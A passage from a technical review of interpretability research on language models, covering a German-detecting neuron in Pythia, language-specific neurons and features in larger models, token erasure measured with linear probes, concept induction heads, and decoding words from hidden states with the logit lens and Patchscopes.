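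The model therefore came to rely on L3N669 only after the neuron could detect German. By checkpoint 13, the neuron already distinguished German from English well, but several checkpoints later the model still performed almost as well without it. The model also predicted the trigrams well from about checkpoint 10 on, and for a long time it could do so without the neuron.

Quirke and colleagues call the result a second-order circuit, meaning one that forms from parts that already exist. Before the circuit formed, German detection helped to predict common German tokens, and the trigram neurons helped to complete trigrams. The connection between them then grew gradually. This fits poorly with the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, in which every capability breaks down into pieces that a language model learns in short, sudden transitions. Quirke and colleagues do not claim to have refuted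 it, partly because the connection may not count as a capability.

### Why connect two circuits that already worked?

The connection is puzzling because it brought no visible benefit. Loss on the trigrams improved only marginally after checkpoint 10, while the model came to depend on the German neuron for predictions it had previously made without that neuron.

Quirke and colleagues suspect that the connection reduces interference. In a two-token detector such as $\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$, where $x$ and $y$ signal the two tokens, interference produces stray values on unrelated text. Suppose an English sentence happens to give $x = 0.7$ and $y = 0.6$. The neuron then has an activation of 0.3 and pushes the prediction slightly toward a German token. Adding an input $g$ from the German neuron and a stricter threshold gives

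$$\text{ReLU}(x + y + g - 2)$$

which is still 1 for the real trigram in German text, since $1 + 1 + 1 - 2 = 1$. For the English sentence the sum is $-0.7$, so the neuron stays off. The new neuron also has exactly the weakness that the ablation reveals: if $g$ is missing, the real trigram gives $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$.

On this account, the model already predicted the trigrams well, so its predictions improve only on other text, where the trigram neurons no longer add noise. This would explain why the loss on the trigrams did not fall, but Quirke and colleagues offer it as speculation and did not test it.

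The way the trigrams were chosen may also account for part of the pattern. They were selected for their dependence on L3N669, presumably in the finished model, so we would expect that dependence to be high at the end of training and lower before. N-grams that relied on the neuron early and later stopped would have been left out. The selection cannot explain everything, because the neuron's effect on German text in general also grew, from 0.4% to over 10%.

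Their other main reservation is that the sudden drop in loss around checkpoint 10 coincides with Pythia's warm-up, a period at the start of training in which the learning rate, which scales each update, rises linearly from a low value. The German neurons and the trigrams may therefore have appeared together because the updates had become large enough, not because the two are related.

### The order in which models learn n-grams

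Belrose, Pope, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested that possibility for n-grams in general. They counted how often each token and each pair of tokens occurs in the Pile, and generated text from the counts. In the unigram version, each token is drawn independently according to its overall frequency. In the bigram version, each token depends only on the one before it. They also made 3-gram and 4-gram versions from a subset of the Pile. They then measured the loss on all four versions for Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at many checkpoints.

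Such text has no structure beyond the chosen n-gram frequencies, so a model that has learned only those frequencies should predict it best, and a model that has also learned the patterns of real sentences will do worse. Loss reached its lowest point first on the unigram text and then on the bigram text, both between steps 64 and 256, and then rose until about step 1,000. Models thus seem to learn the frequencies of single tokens, then of pairs, and then longer patterns that worsen their predictions on artificial text. Loss on the 3-gram and 4-gram text never rose, although the 3-gram curve flattened at about the same time.

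This order fits the early history of the German neuron. The simplest way to use the fact that a text is German is to make common German tokens more likely, which requires only token frequencies for each language. If checkpoint 10 is step 512, the model learned the selected trigrams shortly after the low points for single tokens and pairs.

Larger models later improved again on the artificial text. After step 8,000, the 12-billion-parameter model's loss fell over the course of each bigram sequence, so the model was learning its statistics from the sequence itself. The smallest models instead got worse again late in training. Belrose and colleagues speculate that more sophisticated features displace the early n-gram features in small models, which have less room for both. A similar process might explain why most of the 229 German neurons disappeared, though the experiments did not follow individual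 neurons.

To isolate the effect of the warm-up, the researchers trained versions of the two smallest models, with 14 million and 70 million parameters, using a warm-up of 14,300 steps. This did not consistently change the shape of the n-gram curves, and different random starting points made very little difference either. The order in which models learn n-grams therefore does not seem to be a side effect of the warm-up. The test used artificial text and not the German trigrams, so it does not show whether the German neurons would still appear at the same moment as the trigrams.

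*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) also found that mechanisms in Pythia narrow over training. It tracked the neurons behind a grammatical task at several checkpoints, using a fixed threshold to decide which ones counted. In the one-billion-parameter model, the set shrank from 555 neurons at the first checkpoint to 31 at the last, with one rebound on the way. Most of the neurons in each later set had usually been in the previous one. Both this model and the one with the German neurons started with many candidates and ended with few, but the grammatical neurons already mattered to the task when the set was large, whereas most of the early German neurons never had a measurable effect.

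### Language neurons in larger models

Most later work on larger models looks for sets of neurons for each language, and a common method is language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, which Tang and colleagues proposed in 2024. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) sets out the calculation. For each neuron $j$ and language $k$, $P_{j,k}$ is the share of tokens in that language on which the neuron's activation is above zero. Dividing these values by their sum gives shares $P'_{j,k}$ that add up to one, and the score is their entropy:

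$$\text{LAPE}_j = -\sum_k P'_{j,k} \log P'_{j,k}$$

A low score means the neuron is active mainly in one or a few languages. With nine languages, a neuron equally active in all of them scores $\log 9$, about 2.2, and a neuron active only in German scores 0.

The score measures how exclusive a neuron is to one language, which can differ from how well it detects that language. A neuron that is active on 90% of German tokens and 10% of tokens in each of the other eight languages would be a good German detector, but its score is about 1.7. A neuron that is active on one German token in a thousand and never on the other languages gets a perfect score of 0.

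According to *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026), Tang and colleagues found that switching off the neurons they had identified makes a model worse in the target language. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, found a much smaller effect. They worked with Llama-2-7b and three languages, and selected neurons by two methods, LAPE and their own. Their method traces back from the model's output to measure how much each neuron contributed to it, then looks for neurons whose contributions include unusually extreme values in one language. They set each selected group of neurons to zero and gave the model a standard test in each language. As a control, they did the same with random groups of equal size.

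| Neurons set to zero | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| LAPE, for Vietnamese | 45.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% |
| CRANE, for Vietnamese | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| CRANE, for Chinese | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Random, same number as for Chinese | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |

Removing the LAPE neurons for Vietnamese slightly improved the model's performance in Vietnamese. Removing the neurons that the new method chose had a large effect on Vietnamese, but the English score also fell by more than ten points. Le and Li therefore describe the neurons as selective but not exclusive. The results for Chinese are weaker than their overall summary suggests. Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Vietnamese more than Chinese, and removing random neurons lowered the Chinese score more than removing the chosen ones did.

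Llama-2-7b may not have a separate set of neurons for Chinese. In Llama-3.1-8B, a later model from the same family, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found that 93.3% of the neurons associated with Chinese are shared with one or two other languages. More than half of the Chinese-associated neurons are shared only with Japanese. Methods that look for neurons specific to one language miss almost all of these shared neurons. Written Chinese and Japanese have many characters in common, so the neurons they share might respond to the script more than to either language.

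Such results are hard to reconcile with one neuron per language, and experiments that control the output language also use sets of neurons. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) increased the activations of language-specific neurons in models including Llama-3.1-8B, and the models often produced text in the desired language. The paper acknowledges that it examined isolated, highly specific neurons, while a model might represent a language in a larger network of interacting parts.

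*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) removed just the two sparse autoencoder features most specific to a language in each layer, and loss rose much more in that language than in others. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, removing several French features together raised the loss on French by more than the sum of their separate effects, as expected if the features can partly stand in for each other. Ablating them one at a time therefore underestimates the group's effect.

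*LangFIR* (2026) applied the same test to Llama-3.1-8B. If $\hat d$ is a feature's direction with length one, the ablation replaces each hidden state $x$ with

$$x' = x - \hat d\,\hat d^{\top} x$$

which removes whatever part of $x$ points along that direction. Removing two features for a language again harmed only that language. English was the exception, since removing its features changed almost nothing in most layers. One proposed reason is that information specific to English is mixed up with general concepts. In Pythia-70M, the German neuron likewise left the scores of common English tokens almost unchanged.

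Many neurons may contribute to a single autoencoder feature, so a language with two features could still involve many neurons. A feature can also help identify a language without being exclusive to it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) identified the language of a text by counting how often each language's features were active, and did about as well as fastText, a standard language identification tool.

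Individual neurons can still be a good unit of analysis in models of this size. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. When they set all but about 200 neurons to their average activations, the model still preferred the correct verb form almost as strongly as before. When they set only those 200 to their averages, the preference almost disappeared. The analysis didn't require an autoencoder, but the explanation involves hundreds of neurons even for a simple grammatical rule.

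How much language neurons can help assemble words also depends on which layers they are in. In *LangFIR*, removing language features generally did more harm in later layers. Earlier work had found language-specific neurons near both the input and the output of the network. *Decodable But Not Detachable* found them mainly in the final layers of models trained to follow instructions, and suggests that this training merges the early processing of different languages into a representation that all languages share. In such a model, most German-specific neurons would be well placed to choose the next German token, but would come too late to help the early layers join the pieces of a German word that the model has just read.

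## Token erasure measured with linear probes

Feucht and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, the tokens of a multi-token word or name become hard to read from the hidden state at its last token within roughly the first ten layers. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, both "Star" and "Wars" become hard to read. One would expect the opposite if the model joins the pieces at the last token, because the state there should then hold a record of them. The researchers call this effect token erasure and interpret it as a sign of a process that turns fragments into a representation of the whole word.

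### The probes

For each layer $\ell$, Feucht and colleagues trained five linear probes. Each one takes the hidden state $h_t^{(\ell)}$ at position $t$ and predicts the token at position $t+i$, where the offset $i$ runs from −3 (three tokens back) through 0 (the current token) to 1 (the next token). A probe is a single matrix followed by a softmax:

$$P_i^{(\ell)}(\,\cdot \mid h_t^{(\ell)}) = \text{softmax}\!\left(W_i^{(\ell)}\, h_t^{(\ell)}\right)$$

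Each probe outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so for Llama-2-7b its matrix has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, about 131 million weights. Each model needed 170 probes, counting the embeddings and the model's final output as extra layers. Each probe took six to eight hours to train on one graphics card, so the full set took over a thousand hours of graphics-card time per model.

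The probes were trained on a sample of 428,000 tokens from the Pile, which is small for matrices of this size. Llama-3-8b has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so most of them can appear at most a few times in the sample, and a probe can't learn to predict a token that was never a target in training. The probes' absolute accuracy therefore means little, and the useful evidence is how accuracy differs between layers and between positions.

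On other text from the Pile, the Llama-2-7b probes gradually become less accurate on the current and previous tokens from layer to layer, and more accurate on the next token. This is expected because the vector at each position begins as a lookup of the current token and ends as a prediction of the next one. Erasure is a much faster loss of information about the current and previous tokens at particular positions.

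### Where the drop occurs

The main test used CounterFact, a set of prompts that each require a fact about a named subject, such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". Feucht and colleagues kept only the prompts that the model completed correctly, 5,063 for Llama-2-7b and 5,495 for Llama-3-8b, so the model had some knowledge of each subject. The probes' accuracy in identifying the current and preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers at the last token of the subject, but not at other tokens in the same prompts.

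First and middle tokens of a subject show at most a much smaller drop in probe accuracy than the last token. Being last is not enough to cause the drop, however. When the subject is a single token, the probes recover the previous token, which isn't part of the name, at rates near 100%, even when cases where it is only the marker that opens the text are excluded. Accuracy drops in subjects of two or three tokens, where the token before the last one is part of the name.

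Feucht and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the effect in Llama-2-7b arose because the probes saw too few names in training. Poor training on names should also have lowered accuracy at the first and middle tokens, but accuracy there did not fall. They also counted how often the test sequences occur in the probes' training text, and the median was zero for both subjects and other sequences. The effect remained when they removed the few other sequences that occurred often.

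The same pattern appeared in 500 Wikipedia articles, both at the ends of names identified by the spaCy language-processing library and at 80,606 last tokens of multi-token words. The names exclude types that involve numbers, because Llama-2-7b has separate tokens for digits and might treat them differently. The words were found by splitting the text at spaces, which leaves punctuation attached, so some of the 80,606 "words" are probably ordinary one-token words with a comma or full stop. Llama-3-8b gave similar results on both tests. Names and multi-token words thus behave alike, although the measurements cover only two models from one family.

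### The erasure score

Feucht and colleagues then turned the observation around. If erasure marks the end of a unit, a search for erasure should find the units. They defined a score $\psi$ for any sequence of tokens from position $p$ to position $q$, with length $n = q-p+1$. It is built from the drop in the probability that a probe gives to the correct token between layer 1 and a later layer $L$:

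$$\delta(t,i) = P_i^{(1)}(\text{token } t+i \mid h_t^{(1)}) - P_i^{(L)}(\text{token } t+i \mid h_t^{(L)})$$

They set $L$ to 9, the tenth layer, because the drop is visible by then in both models. At each position in the sequence, the score looks at the two preceding tokens. It adds the drop for a token that belongs to the sequence and subtracts the drop for one that does not:

$$\psi_{p,q} = \frac{\delta(q,0) + \sum_{(t,i)\in I}\delta(t,i) - \sum_{(t,i)\in O}\delta(t,i)}{2n+1}$$

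Here $t$ is a position in the sequence and $i$ is −1 or −2. The set $I$ contains the pairs $(t, i)$ for which the token at $t+i$ lies inside the sequence, and $O$ contains the rest. The score rises when positions in the sequence lose information about earlier tokens in it, and when the last position loses information about its own token. It falls when positions lose information about the one or two tokens just before the sequence, since this suggests that the unit began earlier. Dividing by the number of terms makes scores comparable across sequence lengths.

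Feucht and colleagues explain the penalty with the word "Calgary", which Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits into _Cal, g and ary. This table shows the calculation for the text "go to Calgary", using invented probabilities.

| State at | Token to recover | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | $\delta$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ary | ary | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.70 | +0.70 |
| ary | g | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 | +0.70 |
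| ary | _Cal | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | +0.45 |
| g | _Cal | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.50 | +0.50 |
| g | _to | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| _Cal | _to | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| _Cal | _go | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The contributions add up to 2.20, and dividing by seven gives a score of 0.31. For the shorter sequence g, ary, the two drops that involve _Cal become penalties. The sum is 0.70 + 0.70 − 0.45 − 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.35, and dividing by five gives 0.07. The fragment "ary" alone scores (0.70 − 0.70 − 0.45)/3 = −0.15. The whole word scores highest because the drops stop at its left edge.

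The formula also limits the score when nothing changes outside the sequence. For a three-token sequence, four of the seven terms are inside the sequence and each drop is at most 1, so the maximum score is 4/7, or about 0.57. For a sequence of $n \geq 2$ tokens, the maximum is $(2n-2)/(2n+1)$, which is 0.40 for two tokens and 0.67 for four.

The highest score that Feucht and colleagues report is 0.736, for the three-token sequence "lower case" in Llama-2-7b. Seven times 0.736 is 5.15, and the inside terms can contribute at most 4, so the outside terms must add at least 1.15. Unless the code departs from the printed formula, the probabilities for the tokens before the sequence must therefore have risen between layer 1 and layer 9. Nine of the ten highest-scoring sequences from the Pile are above the ceiling for their length. A very high $\psi$ thus means that the sequence's own tokens became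 harder to read while the tokens before it became easier to read. That may be a good sign of a boundary, but it doesn't measure erasure alone.

### Reading out a vocabulary

To split a document into units, the algorithm scores every sequence of tokens in it. It then goes through the sequences from highest score to lowest and accepts each one that does not overlap a sequence it has already accepted. Single tokens count as sequences, so the accepted sequences always cover the whole document.

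In a Wikipedia passage about the pianist Thelonious Monk, the highest-scoring sequences for Llama-2-7b were "dramatic" (0.58), "twists" (0.56) and "low bass" (0.41). The method left "compositions", "improvisations" and "hesitations" split into fragments. Feucht and colleagues' published code shows how this can happen on the same passage. The fragment "cuss", from "percussive", scored 0.40. Once the algorithm accepted it, the algorithm excluded every longer sequence containing it, which left the ending "ive" on its own with a score of −0.08.

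To list the model's implicit vocabulary, Feucht and colleagues ran the algorithm on 500 documents and kept the multi-token sequences it picked out more than once, with their average scores. They compared this list with the multi-token words and spaCy-identified names in the documents. Precision is the share of listed sequences that match one of these words or names.

| Model | Text | Sequences found | Words or names among them |
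|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | Wikipedia | 1,808 | 44.9% |
| Llama-2-7b | Pile | 1,658 | 29.7% |
| Llama-3-8b | Wikipedia | 892 | about 5% |
| Llama-3-8b | Pile | 819 | about 3% |

Recall was very low. On Wikipedia, the list for Llama-2-7b contained 1.6% of the multi-token words and 1.6% of the names. This is partly because a sequence had to appear at least twice to be listed, which excluded any word that occurs only once in the 500 articles. Precision and recall together imply about 35,000 different multi-token words in the articles, so a list of 1,808 sequences could not have reached much more than 5% recall even if every entry had been a word.

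The results are sensitive to the choice of layer 9. With $L$ set to 5, 13, 17 or 21, precision for words stayed between 31% and 33%, but recall fell to 0.2% or 0.3%, so the method found only a fraction as many words as at layer 9. Feucht and colleagues don't explain why recall peaks so sharply.

Their list for Llama-2-7b has plausible entries such as "North Dakota", "Czech Republic" and "intermittently", alongside odd ones like "enn State" and "0 Women". The list for Llama-3-8b has more long expressions and pieces of code, including "gold medalists", "by per capita income" and the database command "INSERT INTO". They suggest that Llama-3-8b, which has four times as many tokens, already has single tokens for many words, so its implicit vocabulary is made of larger units. That is possible, but some high-scoring sequences are hard to see as units of any kind. In an article about an Australian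 swimmer, the highest-scoring sequence for Llama-3-8b was ". After the Games she commented" plus the opening quotation mark that followed. In a programming question it was "re really brave:", which starts in the middle of "you're".

All these percentages are hard to interpret because nobody has a list of the sequences that a model treats as units. Precision and recall here measure agreement with dictionaries and name lists that people would draw up. If Llama-3-8b does store "by per capita income" as one item, the evaluation counts a correct answer as a mistake. If it does not, the score has picked up something else, such as a common phrase boundary. A missing word is equally ambiguous, because the model may not treat it as a unit or the score may have failed to detect it. Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two cases. They also tested only English and only names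 that the models know, and leave open what happens with invented towns or people who are not famous. Settling whether a listed sequence is a unit would take a different kind of evidence, such as an experiment in which the model handles the sequence as a whole.

### Heads that copy whole words

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) did such an experiment in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, using Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, though they took their units from CounterFact rather than from the list. Earlier work had found induction heads, which are attention heads that copy text one token at a time. When a token occurs for the second time, an induction head attends to the token that followed the first occurrence and makes that token more likely to come next. Feucht, Todd and colleagues asked whether other heads copy a complete word in one step.

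They wrote prompts made of random tokens followed by a multi-token name, and then the same random tokens again. Take "waxwing", which is split into w, ax and wing. The prompt ends just after the second "w", where the model should continue with "ax". In a second version, other random tokens replace the whole first half, so there is nothing to copy. They then patched the output of one head from the first version into the second, at the last random token before the second "w". What the model has to predict at that position is "w". A head that copies only the next token would have no reason to help with "ax", which is two steps ahead. For a set $C$ of 1,024 names, with $c_2$ as the second token of a name, the concept copying score of a head is

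$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\Big(P(c_2 \mid \text{patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{unpatched})\Big)$$

Some heads raised the probability of $c_2$ considerably. In every model, the largest effect on $c_2$ was at least three times the largest effect for random tokens two steps ahead, so these heads do not just copy any short run of tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues call them concept induction heads. They overlap little with the best token-copying heads and are mostly in the early-middle layers. When the model is about to copy "windowpane", tokenized as "window", "p" and "ane", the token heads attend to "window" and the concept heads to "ane". So the concept heads read from the last token of a word, where the probes become less able to recover the word's tokens.

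Feucht, Todd and colleagues separated the two routes by ablation, replacing the outputs of chosen heads with their averages over random text while the model copied or translated a list of ten words. In Llama-2-7b, ablating concept heads lowered accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but not on copying nonsense. Ablating token heads lowered accuracy on copying nonsense but not on the other three tasks. The model could still copy English words after either ablation. With 32 token heads ablated, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence from Nabokov instead of copying it exactly, turning "my comments to his lines" into "my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

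A further test used two prompts, one translating a word from Spanish to Italian and the other translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. When the outputs of the top 80 concept heads were copied from the first prompt into the second, Llama-2-7b often produced the first prompt's word in Chinese. The information these heads move is therefore closer to a word's meaning than to its spelling.

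The separation between the two routes is not always clean. Ablating token heads gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9b, and single-token words showed a weaker contrast between the routes. Some heads attend both to the next token and to the end of the word. Still, the experiments show more than erasure does, because they change the model's behaviour by intervening on the heads that read from the ends of words. They do not show that erasure makes the states at the ends of words useful, or that the sequences with a high $\psi$ are the ones these heads copy.

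### What becomes of the lost information

Probe accuracy may drop because the model has deleted the information, because the model has stored it in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or because the new representation of the word is so strong that it masks what remains of the tokens. Feucht and colleagues' explanation is closest to deletion. They suggest that the model may overwrite "Star" and "Wars" while it forms a representation of *Star Wars*. Voita and colleagues found neurons in OPT that could do this, because they suppress the token that activates them.

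Token erasure is probably not complete in the strictest sense. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different input texts almost never lead to the same hidden states, and found no collisions in billions of tests on six models. They also built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input from the hidden states. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the proof's main results are about the final hidden state at the last position of the input. They also apply at the last token of a word, because later tokens do not affect the hidden state there.

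But the proof is limited as evidence. Two states count as different even if the difference is too small for any later layer to use. The final state can also differ because a late attention head copied the fragments again from their own positions, so a difference there doesn't show whether layer 9 had lost them.

It is harder to rule out that the model keeps the information but encodes it differently. Feucht and colleagues used only linear probes and trained each one on all kinds of tokens together. If the model encodes previous tokens differently at the ends of words, a probe fitted mostly to other positions would do badly there even though the information is still present. Probes trained only on the ends of words, or small nonlinear probes, could test this. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that a small MLP might recover more spelling information than its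 own linear probes do.

Other measurements are consistent with token information changing form rather than being erased. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes to recover the current token at every depth. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, then fell, partly recovered in later layers and fell again near the end. The recovery means the loss in the middle layers was not permanent, although attention heads could have brought the information back from elsewhere. The probes covered tokens in general, not specifically the last tokens of words.

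A more direct test uses the model's own weights to read hidden states. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) took the 80 strongest token induction heads of Llama-2-7b and summed the matrices that determine what each head copies. Applying this "token lens" to a hidden state keeps the part that those heads would pass on. They ran words through the model and took the state at the last token of each. With the lens, "coding" − "code" + "dance" comes out near "dancing", and arithmetic on such spelling changes worked better than it did with the raw states. So these states still hold some information about the written form that existing heads can use. But a word's ending is often the last token itself, so the result is weaker evidence about the earlier tokens, which matter most for erasure.

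Names offer better evidence. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) got models to write out multi-token names from representations derived from the models' hidden states, including names not seen in training. A model could have recalled the spelling of a famous name from memory once it had identified the entity, but it could not do this for an unseen name, so the representation must carry the spelling in some form. However, they also looked beyond the state at the last token, so part of the spelling may come from other positions.

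In the dual-route experiments, the concept heads attend mostly to the end of "waxwing", and their output makes "ax" more likely, which means that the model can get from the assembled word back to its pieces. Token induction heads find their place using information about the previous token, which earlier layers store at each position. This is the same information that probes fail to recover at the end of a word. If it were really gone, these heads should fail to copy the last piece of a familiar word. The list-copying tasks don't test this, since Feucht, Todd and colleagues scored only the first token of each answer.

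## Whole words decoded from hidden states

If the model replaces a word's fragments with one representation, as token erasure suggests, the word should be readable from the hidden state at its last token. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested this in *From Tokens to Words*, mainly on Llama-2-7b. They repeated the main experiments on Llama-3-8b, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B and found similar curves across layers, though the peaks differed in height.

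### Telling words from nonwords

The first test checked only whether the last token's hidden state differs between real words and nonwords. Kaplan and colleagues took 10,000 English words from a corpus of Project Gutenberg books. Of these words, 53% have two tokens, 37.3% have three and the rest have four. They made the nonwords by shuffling tokens between words while keeping each token in the kind of position it came from, so the "ing" of "directing" still ends a nonword. A classifier therefore can't succeed by spotting a token in an odd place.

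At each layer, a nearest-neighbour classifier labelled a new vector using the labels of the four training vectors closest to it. This classifier has no weights to train, so it succeeds only if words and nonwords already lie in different regions. Accuracy was close to the chance level of 50% in the first layers, rose between layers 2 and 6, peaked at 89% at layer 13 and slipped after layer 20.

The classifier might be detecting common token sequences instead of words. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment at the second-to-last token of words with three or more tokens, where accuracy reached only 61%. They conclude that the high score depends on the word being complete. But a classifier that only detected unusual sequences would also do worse at the earlier position, because it would have less evidence. In a three-token word, the second token completes one pair of adjacent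 tokens, while the last token completes two.

The classifier's errors suggest that word frequency plays some part. The real words it rejected were often rare, such as "Unitarianism" and "killy", while the nonwords it accepted, such as "nonwith" and "quadruropic", resembled real words. The classifier only labels a string as a word or a nonword, so its success does not show whether the hidden state identifies the particular word.

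### The logit lens

To identify the word, Kaplan and colleagues adapted the logit lens, a method that a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. After its last layer, a model multiplies the final vector by its unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per token, and obtains a score for every possible next token. As *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) sets out, the logit lens applies the same step to the hidden state $h^{(\ell)}$ after an earlier layer $\ell$:

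$$\text{scores}^{(\ell)} = W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}\!\left(h^{(\ell)}\right)$$

LayerNorm is the rescaling the model normally applies before the unembedding. The token with the highest score is what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. In GPT-2, the correct next token tends to appear around the middle layers, and later layers make it more probable.

To test whether a hidden state represents the word that has just ended, Kaplan and colleagues modified the logit lens by replacing the unembedding matrix with the embedding table. They then read out the token whose embedding aligns best with the hidden state. At the end of "cats", this method tests for "cats" itself, whereas the ordinary logit lens would look for a continuation such as "are". Measuring alignment by cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the vectors, gave nearly the same results.

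Later measurements support decoding with the embedding table. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) compared it with the ordinary logit lens on the vectors of multi-token words, each paired with a single-token word. Among 13,571 candidates, the paired word had a median rank of 7 with the embedding table and 96 with the logit lens.

### Split and misspelled words

This readout can only return words that have their own token. Kaplan and colleagues took such words from Wikipedia text and randomly split each one longer than three characters into two to five tokens, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They gave the model the article's 100 preceding tokens as context. The retrieval rate is the share of words for which the original word's embedding is the closest in the vocabulary to the hidden state.

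In Llama-2-7b, the rate starts to climb after layer 4, is high from layer 8 and peaks at over 80% around layer 15. It then falls, possibly because the hidden state turns into a prediction of the next token. Without the 100 tokens of context, the rates were only slightly lower, so the model mostly identifies the word from its own tokens rather than from the surrounding context.

The correct word is harder to retrieve when the input is misspelled. Kaplan and colleagues swapped two adjacent characters, deleted one or inserted one, which usually makes the tokenizer split the word into several tokens. For example, it splits "develpoment" into "de", "vel", "p" and "oment". The retrieval rate for the correctly spelled word peaked at about 40%, also around layer 15. In those cases, the hidden state is closest to the embedding of the correct word, although the model received neither that token nor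 that spelling. The remaining cases are hard to interpret, because a hidden state that accurately represented the misspelled form would also count as a failure.

### Patchscopes

Words that the tokenizer normally splits have no embedding to compare with. *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, which also studies artificially split words, leaves open whether its findings carry over to such words for the same reason. Kaplan and colleagues instead had the model write the word out, using a method that Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, had developed. For "unhappiness", which consists of "un", "h" and "appiness", it works as follows:

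1. Run the model on the text that contains the word, and store the hidden state at "appiness" after a chosen layer.
2. Start a second run on the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", where X is a placeholder.
3. Put the stored vector in the place of X at the model's input, where the embedding of a single token would normally go.
4. Let the model generate text. The attempt succeeds if it produces all the tokens of "unhappiness".

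The original text is absent from the second run, so the model cannot copy the word from it. In the general method, the experimenter can also transform the vector before inserting it, insert it at a later layer, or insert it into a different model. The logit lens is the special case in which the vector goes straight to the last layer. The more general version was developed partly because readouts against the vocabulary are much less accurate in early layers.

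Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a prompt asking for a description to decode the hidden state at "Great" in "Alexander the Great" at successive layers. The decoded name was first "Great Britain", then "the Great Depression" and finally "Alexander the Great". The correct name appears after further layers have processed the earlier tokens.

With vectors from layers 5 to 7, Llama-2-7b wrote out the correct multi-token word in 64% of cases. For 77.4% of the words, at least one layer worked. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the other 22.6% may be missing from the model's inner lexicon. They later ran a similar test while selecting words to add to the vocabulary. It succeeded for 72.9% of the multi-token words from Wikipedia and 58.3% of those from biomedical abstracts, but only 16.0% of those from Arabic Wikipedia, although they tried only Arabic words that occurred at least 50 times in the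 test text.

Patchscopes peaks about ten layers earlier than the adapted logit lens. The lens compares the vector directly with the embeddings, while Patchscopes runs it through the whole network again, which can complete an unfinished representation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the computation after patching can add information, so the vector may not have contained everything the model writes. The layer at which a word becomes decodable therefore depends partly on the decoder. Kaplan and colleagues' summary that most words can be decoded after three to five layers fits their Patchscopes results better than their logit lens results.

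### How guessing affects the rates

The three experiments on Llama-2-7b each give one rate for the best layer and a higher one for words decoded in at least one layer:

| Input | Readout | Best layer | At least one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token word, split | Input embeddings | over 80% | 93.2% |
| Single-token word, misspelled | Input embeddings | about 40% | 66% |
| Multi-token word | Patchscopes | 64% | 77.4% |

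The best-layer figure is too low if different words are ready at different layers. The other figure counts a word decoded at any of about thirty layers, so a word that appears at only one layer counts as much as one that persists for ten. Chance matches are negligible for the split words, since a random pick from 32,000 tokens at each of 32 layers would hit the right one for about one word in a thousand. Partial information is a greater concern, because a state may hold enough about the pieces to suggest the right word without representing it. This affects more lenient counts more, such as the one in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026), which uses the embedding readout on words typed as single characters and checks the five closest tokens instead of one.

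Morand and colleagues measured how well models can guess names, using news text and two families of models, Pythia and Microsoft's small Phi models. For each layer, they trained one vector that takes the place of a written prompt and makes the model write out a name when given its hidden state. They kept the rest of the model fixed. Given the hidden state at the name's last token, the best models wrote out up to 65% of the names exactly.

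Phi-2 also got 33% of the names right when the input was only the embedding of the last token, which contains no information about the earlier tokens. About 13% of the names are single tokens in the Pythia tokenizer. Even if Phi-2 got all of those right, it must have completed roughly another 20% of the names from their final token alone. Training the vector on other names probably encouraged such completions. Kaplan and colleagues' fixed prompt may produce fewer of them, which is consistent with the success rates they report rising steeply only around layers 3 and 4.

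Morand and colleagues also trained new vectors to decode random three-token sequences instead of names, and Phi-2 recovered only 9% of them. A token's hidden state therefore does not usually hold the two preceding tokens in a form this method can extract, and names are an exception. Names may do better partly because a model that has seen a name often can complete it from an incomplete cue during decoding, which is impossible for a random sequence.

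### Words that no layer gives back

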